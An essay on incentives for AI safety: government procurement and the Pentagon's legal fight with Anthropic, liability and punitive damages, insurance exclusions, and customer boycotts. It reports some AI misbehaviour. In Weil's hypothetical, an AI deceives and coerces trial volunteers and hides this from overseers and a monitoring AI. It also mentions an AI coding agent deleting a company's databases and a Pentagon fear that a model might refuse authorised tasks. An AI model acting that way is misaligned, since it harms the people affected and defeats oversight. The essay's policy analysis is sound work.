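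Auditors can charge the company they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with rules on independence, CIO Dive reported. Even with both measures, auditors still have some reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses whom to hire next year. The software industry group BSA objected that the state risked favouring particular tests before the methods had matured. That worry is reasonable, but it would have been more serious if passing the tests had protected companies from lawsuits.

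### The government as a customer

Governments can also encourage safety through what they buy. In the mid-1980s, when few new cars had airbags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with them, and Ford later offered them to ordinary buyers. An agency could similarly refuse to buy an AI model that nobody outside the company had tested.

The US Department of Defense has the influence to try to change what AI developers do through its contracts. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed and interviewed AI companies and found that they saw the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. But a developer may be able to meet the government's terms with a separate product. Anthropic, for example, made ClaudeGov, a version of its Claude models for government users. A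 safety feature in ClaudeGov need not appear in the version everyone else uses.

Governments can also use this influence against a developer's own restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down in February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March.

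The designation mattered more than the loss of Anthropic's Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million. The designation let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their defence work. The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic's challenges in two courts had opposite results.

In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was invalid under its statute and was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), which allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude. The Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work off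 Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

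### Was Claude a risk to the Pentagon?

The Pentagon argues that armed forces cannot depend on a tool that might refuse an order. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which is much of what the department's suppliers do. The appeals court accepted that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

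The evidence for the fear was weaker than the ruling might suggest. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after delivering it, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any software supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the statute covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

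Anthropic objects to being punished but doesn't dispute that the Pentagon can buy a different model. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision before completing the required review, and argued that companies cannot promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

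OpenAI's Pentagon contracts make it harder to explain the designation by Anthropic's restrictions alone. OpenAI says these contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' terms may differ in important ways, such as who decides whether a use is forbidden. But if the Pentagon can work with a supplier that has such similar limits, it is more plausible that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, as Anthropic suspects.

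By late November the pressure had not made Anthropic give up its restrictions, but it could still work on other developers. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan. A smaller developer that sells mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its business by refusing the same request. In the cost model, this kind of pressure raises the cost of keeping a safeguard, whereas the order for airbags raised the reward for having one.

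## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the risks they create?

Under liability rules, once someone has been hurt, a court can examine what happened and order the company responsible to pay. The government doesn't have to estimate in advance how dangerous each developer is, as it would to set a risk charge. Most of these rules belong to tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm even if they had no contract with whoever caused it.

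Law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability is better suited to AI than a tax. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he explains that a tax suits carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from each ton, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The risk from AI is hard to measure in advance, but an accident is often easy to trace. Weil would also rather have insurers than hired auditors judge AI developers.

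### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American law applies strict liability to activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people take care, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil puts frontier AI development in the same category.

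In the cost model, *s* is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for. Under strict liability, *s* is 1 as long as victims can always identify the developer, prove their case and collect the money. Under negligence, *s* is 1 if the developer spends less on safety than the court considers reasonable, and 0 otherwise. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with an accident that would do $100 billion of harm and a starting risk of 1% a year.

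| Rule | Safety spending | Remaining yearly risk | Developer's expected damages | Victims' expected unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $150m | 0.05% | $50m | None |
| Negligence, court requires $150m | $150m | 0.05% | None | $50m |
| Negligence, court requires $50m | $50m | 0.37% | None | $370m |
| Negligence, court requires $250m | $150m | 0.05% | $50m | None |

In the last row, the developer finds it cheaper to be negligent and pay damages than to meet the court's standard. A standard that is too low does much more harm, and Weil thinks negligence law would set one. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliable, so reasonable care would mean following established practices. A developer that invented a better practice would gain little from it in court. Under strict liability, developers benefit from anything they do to reduce the harm, and judges don't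 have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a very technical field.

Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a model would earn $170 million before safety costs and damages. Under negligence with the $150 million standard, the developer would make $20 million by releasing it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million, so it would not release the model.

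Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability would hinder innovation for this reason. Weil, replying to them, argues that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful work directly. But a developer counts only the benefits it can charge for. A medical model that earns $170 million might be worth billions to patients, and strict liability would stop its release unless it received a subsidy.

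### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

A court cannot collect more than a company has, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. If *W* is the most a developer can pay and *H* is the harm, then

s ≤ W / H

Press reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before its stock market listing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company worth $1.5 trillion that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay at most 15% of it. It would likely pay less, because much of its value is expected future profit and its shares would collapse after a catastrophe. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, or 1.3% of that harm, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

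Suppose the accident in the example would do $10 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion. A developer that had to pay for all of it would spend about $380 million on safety, leaving a 0.0005% yearly risk of the accident. A developer that could lose at most $1.5 trillion would spend about $285 million and leave a risk nearly seven times as high. It would spend no more if the accident could do $100 trillion of harm, because the most it could lose would still be $1.5 trillion.

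A start-up worth $10 billion would spend only $35 million on reducing the same danger, leaving a yearly risk of 0.5%. Liability therefore has the least effect on developers with the least to lose, and their lower safety costs help them compete with richer rivals. A rich developer could also limit its liability by putting its riskiest project into a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts let victims claim against the parent company.

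### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making companies pay earlier, after accidents small enough for them to afford. If a system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have done far more, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

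In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

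A large developer could pay $2 billion, but that amount gives the right incentive only if every deployment of such a system leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten did, a court would have to award $20 billion to deter the developer equally. If one in a thousand did, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller accidents first, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 somewhat supports his view, because it revealed dangerous behaviour before a catastrophe. But near-miss damages require a victim who is willing to sue, and a company that depends on the developer's models may prefer not to.

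### Can a jury put a price on a disaster that didn't happen?

If the jury in the clinical trial case had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, punitive damages would have been $200 million, compared with $20 billion at 2%. Weil calls estimating this chance a formidable challenge, but argues that any policy on AI risk depends at least implicitly on a similar estimate. A regulator has to make it in advance, while a jury has seen how the system failed and can hear experts from both sides. That is a fair answer to people who favour strict regulation, but a jury has to set a sum, while a regulator can require a sensible test without deciding whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%.

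American courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents, and they are reluctant to award many times the ordinary compensation, such as the 200 times in Weil's example. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but he would prefer legislatures to do it, because developers will change their behaviour only if they expect to be liable, and waiting for test cases could take too long.

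A more awkward objection is that developers might learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. The developer in the example could train its system never to deceive trial volunteers, but leave it just as likely to deceive people in other situations. In the online exchange *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a potential problem. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. Damages would be high if measures that halved this kind of accident also roughly halved the risk of catastrophe, and low if they hardly changed it. The principle is sensible, but to apply it the jury would need a second number that nobody can yet measure.

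Courts can't make developers pay for some of the harm they contribute to. In Weil's hypothetical, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then rushes to release something dangerous. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm. Victims abroad may also win a judgment that the developer's home state won't enforce. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

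### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Victims will bring claims under the national laws that implement it. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, so the EU has no liability law written specifically for AI.

In the United States, much depends on whether a chatbot is a product, because product liability law has traditionally covered goods and not services. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed the case to go ahead, without deciding whether the company was liable. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design, but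 not where it lay in the ideas the app expressed.

Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle the case and several similar suits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. The judge then dismissed the Florida case before it reached a verdict, according to *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (Mealey's, 2026). Secret terms weaken the deterrent because other developers and their insurers cannot tell how much such a death is likely to cost them.

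Juries may be willing to hold companies liable for how they design software. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* finds that courts are extending the same focus on design to AI chatbots.

OpenAI now faces claims of this kind from governments as well as families. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued it, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states had coordinated their complaints and shared the same lawyers, and private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week (Bernard and Hendrix (2026),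 in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) covers three private suits, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two by people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. These claims are unproven.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion plus interest over books it had used to train its models, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. The settlement shows that a developer can pay damages on the scale of Weil's example. It gives developers a reason to be careful about copyright, but not to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

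### How an insurer can influence a developer

An insured developer can have the same reason to be careful as an uninsured one if its premium depends on its spending on safety. If the premium were fixed, a fully insured developer would save money by spending nothing on safety, because the insurer would pay any damages. An insurer that expected this would charge at least $1 billion a year in the $100 billion example. But if the insurer could verify that the developer was spending $150 million on safety, it could reduce the premium to about $50 million plus its own costs and profit.

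An insurer asks what the developer's systems do and how the developer controls them, then estimates the likely claims and sets a price. It has little evidence for that estimate because the technology changes quickly and there have been few past losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer could send auditors to test the safeguards and charge less if they work. Lawyers already advise companies to improve their internal controls on AI before applying for cover, for example in National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*.

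Insurers can also attach conditions. Bloomberg Law describes AI policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so the customer would have to tell the insurer before switching models. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic admits that developers cannot fully control what a model does.

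An insurer that is still worried can limit how much it will pay. A $5 million cyber policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. The insurer can also exclude AI claims or refuse to sell a policy. Refusal stops a developer from operating only if a law, a customer or an investor requires it to have insurance.

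### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. With the broadest, a company's general liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage or claims such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity" (National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*).

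By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that no insurer offered replacement coverage on the regulated "admitted" market in August.

A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show that the insurer has used it. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), he said that without exclusions, insurers might refuse some customers entirely. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would cover AI for a higher premium.

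Infosecurity Magazine reports that the leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But these policies are usually written for cases where someone broke in. In April 2026, an AI coding agent with valid credentials deleted the databases of the company PocketOS. There was no intruder, so a cyber policy might not have paid.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they can shift the cost back to developers. A hospital that loses its cover for AI mistakes has a reason to ask the developer to pay for them instead. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. If these promises extend to accidents, they raise Anthropic's *s* without any change in the law.

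Insurers also have reason to be cautious because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the customers' accidents are independent, it will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If the customers all use one model that fails once a century, and the failure leads to a claim on every policy, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year of the failure. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

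### What Anthropic told investors about its insurance

Anthropic warns in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that its existing insurance may be insufficient for harm caused by misuse or by a model's own behaviour. It says a catastrophe could exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all.

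Companies that sell shares have good reason to mention anything that might go wrong, and the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are normal. But Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover the full $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that insurance for directors and officers, which helps pay for shareholder lawsuits and other claims, was becoming more expensive.

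An uninsured developer bears all of its liability risk up to the value of its assets, which is good for deterrence. But no insurer examines its safety work, and victims can claim only against the developer's own assets.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Weil argues that insurance would bring a more cautious party, the insurer, into the decision to release a model. American fire insurers are a good precedent because their prices encouraged towns to enforce safety codes. But legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often do little to reduce risk.

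The AI insurance market in 2026 looks more like the one Abraham and Schwarcz describe. Adding an exclusion or a low limit to a policy is much cheaper than hiring people who can evaluate a frontier model. An insurer that paid for better testing methods would also share the benefit with competitors, who could sell cover to the same developer the following year.

Fire insurers could recommend cheap, proven precautions because they had many fires to learn from. Insurers may eventually learn in the same way from common AI accidents, such as deleted databases and wrong medical notes. But they will not build up a similar record of catastrophes, and their policy limits give them little reason to study such events. An insurer that sells $1 billion of cover loses $1 billion whether the accident costs $1 billion or $10 trillion. In the earlier example, a yearly risk of 0.0033% would add only about $33,000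 to a fair premium for that policy, less than it would cost to employ one expert to investigate the risk.

### Compulsory cover for reactors and tankers

Governments can require companies to buy insurance, as they do for nuclear power and oil tankers. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance up to a limit and caps their liability at that limit, so the public bears most of the risk of damage above it. Tanker owners must carry a certificate of insurance against oil pollution, and their liability is also capped.

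An official can easily check a ship's certificate without being able to judge whether the ship is safe. Similarly, a country without AI experts could demand proof of insurance before letting a foreign model into its market, and leave the technical assessment to the insurer.

The caps are harder to justify for AI. Suppose a law required every developer to carry $20 billion of insurance and capped liability at the same amount. The table shows the effect in the $100 billion example if insurers could see each developer's safety work and set premiums accordingly.

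| Developer's worth | *s* and remaining yearly risk before the law | *s* and remaining yearly risk after the law |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 0.1, with a risk of 0.5% | 0.2, with a risk of 0.25% |
| $1.5tn | 1, with a risk of 0.05% | 0.2, with a risk of 0.25% |

Although the insurance requirement makes the small company safer, the cap makes the large one more dangerous. Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because of the cap. He says nuclear regulators know how to make plants safe and can enforce safety standards, so the liability rules only have to make sure victims are paid. Nobody can yet write rules that would make highly capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves.

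Weil's alternative is compulsory insurance without a cap on liability, with the required amount rising as models become more capable. Developers that could not get affordable cover, or raise enough capital to do without it, could not deploy the model. He admits that this is partly regulation. If the law required $10 trillion of cover, it would effectively ban the model, since no insurer could supply that much. If it required $100 billion, Anthropic could meet the requirement with money it had on hand, without any insurer assessing the model.

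## Can customers push developers toward safety?

Customers can refuse to buy an unsafe model before any legislature, court or insurer acts. Their refusal will influence the developer only if they can tell which models are safe, care enough to choose accordingly, and have an alternative to buy. Enough customers must also refuse for the developer to notice.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains when a market rewards safety by itself. If companies and customers both know how safe each product is, customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them. A company that expects to sell to the same people for years then invests in safety to protect its sales and reputation.

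Askell and colleagues, all OpenAI researchers at the time, doubt that the market for AI works this way. Customers can't check a neural network, just as passengers can't check aviation software. Waiting for accidents to show which systems are dangerous is a poor strategy if the first serious accident could be irreversible. If one model gave its developer an enormous lead, the developer might have little reason to care what customers thought. Customers also have no influence over a model they have never heard of, such as one a developer uses only internally.

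Competition can weaken the incentive further, because a developer that cuts its testing gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid a race to cut testing because regulators, courts and customers together make safety failures expensive. On this view, customer pressure is most useful alongside the other routes.

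### Harm to the buyer and harm to strangers

Even well-informed customers have much more reason to pay for their own safety than for other people's. Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers and is considering two safety measures, each costing $100 million a year, or $10 per subscriber. The first would make the model's medical advice more reliable and save the average subscriber $30 a year in expected harm. The second would stop criminals from using the model for fraud and save strangers $300 million a year.

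Each measure prevents harm worth three times its cost. Subscribers who understood the first measure would gladly pay another $10 for it, but they would pay for the second only out of conscience. If a fifth of them each paid an extra $30 for the second measure, the developer would collect $60 million and still lose $40 million on it.

A catastrophe would hurt customers as well as everyone else. But one person's subscription hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe, so each customer can reasonably leave others to pay for preventing it.

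There is some evidence that people would pay to protect themselves. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June and asked them to choose between hypothetical plans. They most valued a guarantee that no human would review their conversations, which was worth $11.20 a month to them. They weren't spending real money, so the true figure may be lower. This preference could conflict with other people's safety, because a developer that suspects a user of planning a cyberattack may want a person to read the conversation.

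### What happened to ChatGPT after QuitGPT?

In late January 2026, a group of mostly young American activists started QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated to President Trump's political fund, and to the immigration agency ICE's use of a résumé-screening tool built on OpenAI's technology. By mid-February more than 17,000 people had signed up, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. The organisers later claimed 700,000 pledges, a figure that Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* could not verify.

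ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in December 2025, so it would have lost less than 0.1% of them even if all 700,000 people had kept their pledges. If all of those people had also been paying subscribers, OpenAI would have lost 1.4% of the roughly 50 million subscribers it reported at the end of February.

The Pentagon dispute caused a sharper reaction. On Friday 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published the app-tracking company Sensor Tower's estimates for the next few days:

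| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| People in the US uninstalling ChatGPT, Saturday | Up 295% on the day before |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's US store, Saturday | Up 775% on the day before |
| US downloads of Claude, Saturday | Up 51% on the day before |
| Daily US users of ChatGPT | Down 2% on the week before |
| Daily users of ChatGPT worldwide, Monday | Up 3% on the day before |

The most dramatic figures count how many people reacted in a single day, while the 2% is the drop in ChatGPT users. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. Claude had also been rising before the deal, from 124th in Apple's US rankings on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February.

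*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge in downloads supports Anthropic's claim that its mission and commercial interests align. That is possible, but downloading an app is free, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) said at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. In Zou's June survey, 86% of American AI users had used ChatGPT in the past month, and 58% used it as their main assistant, compared with 7% for Claude. ChatGPT plainly kept its lead, though without an identical survey from January, these figures can't show how many people switched permanently.

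A lack of alternatives doesn't explain this, since four in five of the people Zou surveyed had tried a second assistant and 43% used different assistants for different tasks. People also say they would leave over price. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey that included 69 paying ChatGPT users, about 35% said they would switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools altogether after a moderate price rise. People often say they will cancel and then don't, so this figure isn't comparable with Sensor Tower's 2%.

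The customers who left were angry about political donations, immigration enforcement, surveillance and weapons, all of which they could read about in the news. Neither protest was about whether OpenAI tested its models adequately. One developer in Singapore was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding before the donation prompted them to cancel.

### When do boycotts change a company's conduct?

A boycott can succeed without doing much damage to sales. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give way when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, and when their sales or reputation were already falling.

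In *Consumers' Activism*, Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017) studied a boycott that did reduce sales. In summer 2011, Israelis organised on Facebook against the price of cottage cheese. Demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Manufacturers cut their prices at once, and prices were still low six years later. The cuts were larger than the change in demand could explain, which suggests that manufacturers also feared the boycott would spread to other products or the government would bring back price controls.

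A boycott over AI safety would have to recruit people who couldn't see the problem and might gain little from solving it, whereas everyone who bought cottage cheese could see the price and gained when it fell.

In March, three days after OpenAI announced the Pentagon deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed it and said that the contract would be amended to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans more clearly. Some of OpenAI's own employees had also objected, so pressure from customers may not have been the only cause. OpenAI gave up fairly little, since it kept the contract. But it made the concession when ChatGPT's user numbers had barely changed, which fits King's finding about publicity.

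Individual users may also matter to developers for more than their subscription fees. According to The New Republic (2026), Anthropic's prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work. A developer that loses individual users' goodwill could therefore lose business contracts later.

### What a business can ask for

Businesses can judge a supplier better than individuals can, because they can ask questions before they sign a contract. A large company usually uses a security questionnaire to ask where the supplier stores data, who can see it, how the supplier tests its defences and what it does after a breach. The supplier often answers with an independent auditor's report or a certificate. The buyer's security team then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or asks the supplier to fix something first.

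The contract turns some of these answers into obligations. It might require the developer to report a breach within a set time, give notice before changing or withdrawing a model, and not train on the customer's data. It can also specify who pays if something goes wrong and when the customer may end the agreement. If the developer breaks one of these promises, the customer can sue without waiting for a regulator.

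Audit rights go further, because they let the customer or someone it appoints inspect the supplier instead of relying on its answers. Few customers could obtain these rights from a frontier developer by bargaining alone. But the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to include them in contracts with technology suppliers if the service supports a critical or important function. A bank that built such a function on a frontier model would have to insist on these rights, and the developer would have to grant them or lose the sale.

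Businesses also care about some harm to other people. A hospital can be sued if a model gives its patients the wrong dose, so it has a reason to test for that. It has much less reason to check whether the same model would help a criminal attack a different hospital. Ordinary security questionnaires reflect this and focus mainly on whether the supplier will protect the customer's data and keep the service running.

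### How much bargaining power do customers have?

Anthropic's prospectus shows how unevenly bargaining power is distributed. The company's two largest customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest provided about a quarter in total. The New Republic puts the current share of the top two, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, at about a fifth. Both accounts can be right only if each of those two customers provides almost exactly 10%.

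Anthropic would have to take a demand from either customer seriously, whether it was for more safety or fewer safeguards, and the revenue figures don't show which the customer would prefer. Microsoft's interests are particularly hard to predict because it also sells Anthropic's models, invests in the company and competes with it.

Most other customers are far too small to negotiate alone. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. A customer that spent $100,000 provided about 0.0003% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue. More than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million each. If a thousand of them demanded the same safety term, they would represent at least $1 billion, or almost 3% of revenue. Hospitals already buy supplies through joint purchasing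 groups, which could make such a demand for their members.

Cloud companies could have more influence than any group of hospitals. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer and keep a fee (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). If all three required an independent safety test before listing a model, the requirement would affect nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. However, they might be reluctant to apply it to their own models.

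Switching is also harder for a business than for a person who already has two AI apps on their phone. In a Zapier survey of 500 American executives, cited by ITPro, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Such a company can threaten not to renew its contract, but it can hardly leave immediately in response to a safety report.

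### When customers oppose a safeguard

Anthropic presents its commitment to safety on the first page of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the company also warns there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", The New Republic reports. Anthropic's dispute with its business customers over data shows that a safeguard can reduce sales even if it doesn't make the model less capable.

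In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of cyberattack. Many businesses were used to suppliers that kept nothing. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic predicted the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers objected, and OpenAI offered eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models and began testing a system that would hide their prompts even from OpenAI.

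On 23 November, Anthropic introduced an alternative that it had developed with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the conversation and decide how to respond.

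The customers had a legitimate complaint, since a law firm has to keep its clients' secrets. The compromise should also work well when an intruder or a rogue employee misuses an account, because the customer will want to stop them. It works less well if the customer itself is the attacker. Potential victims had the most to gain from the original policy, but they weren't Anthropic's customers, so they had no contract to cancel.

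It is uncertain how much business Anthropic lost because of the policy. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions data retention as one possible reason, but he also thinks some of Anthropic's models disappointed users while OpenAI's new model impressed them.

### Would a safety label help?

Labels and ratings could give customers information that they cannot gather themselves. The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and the paper estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

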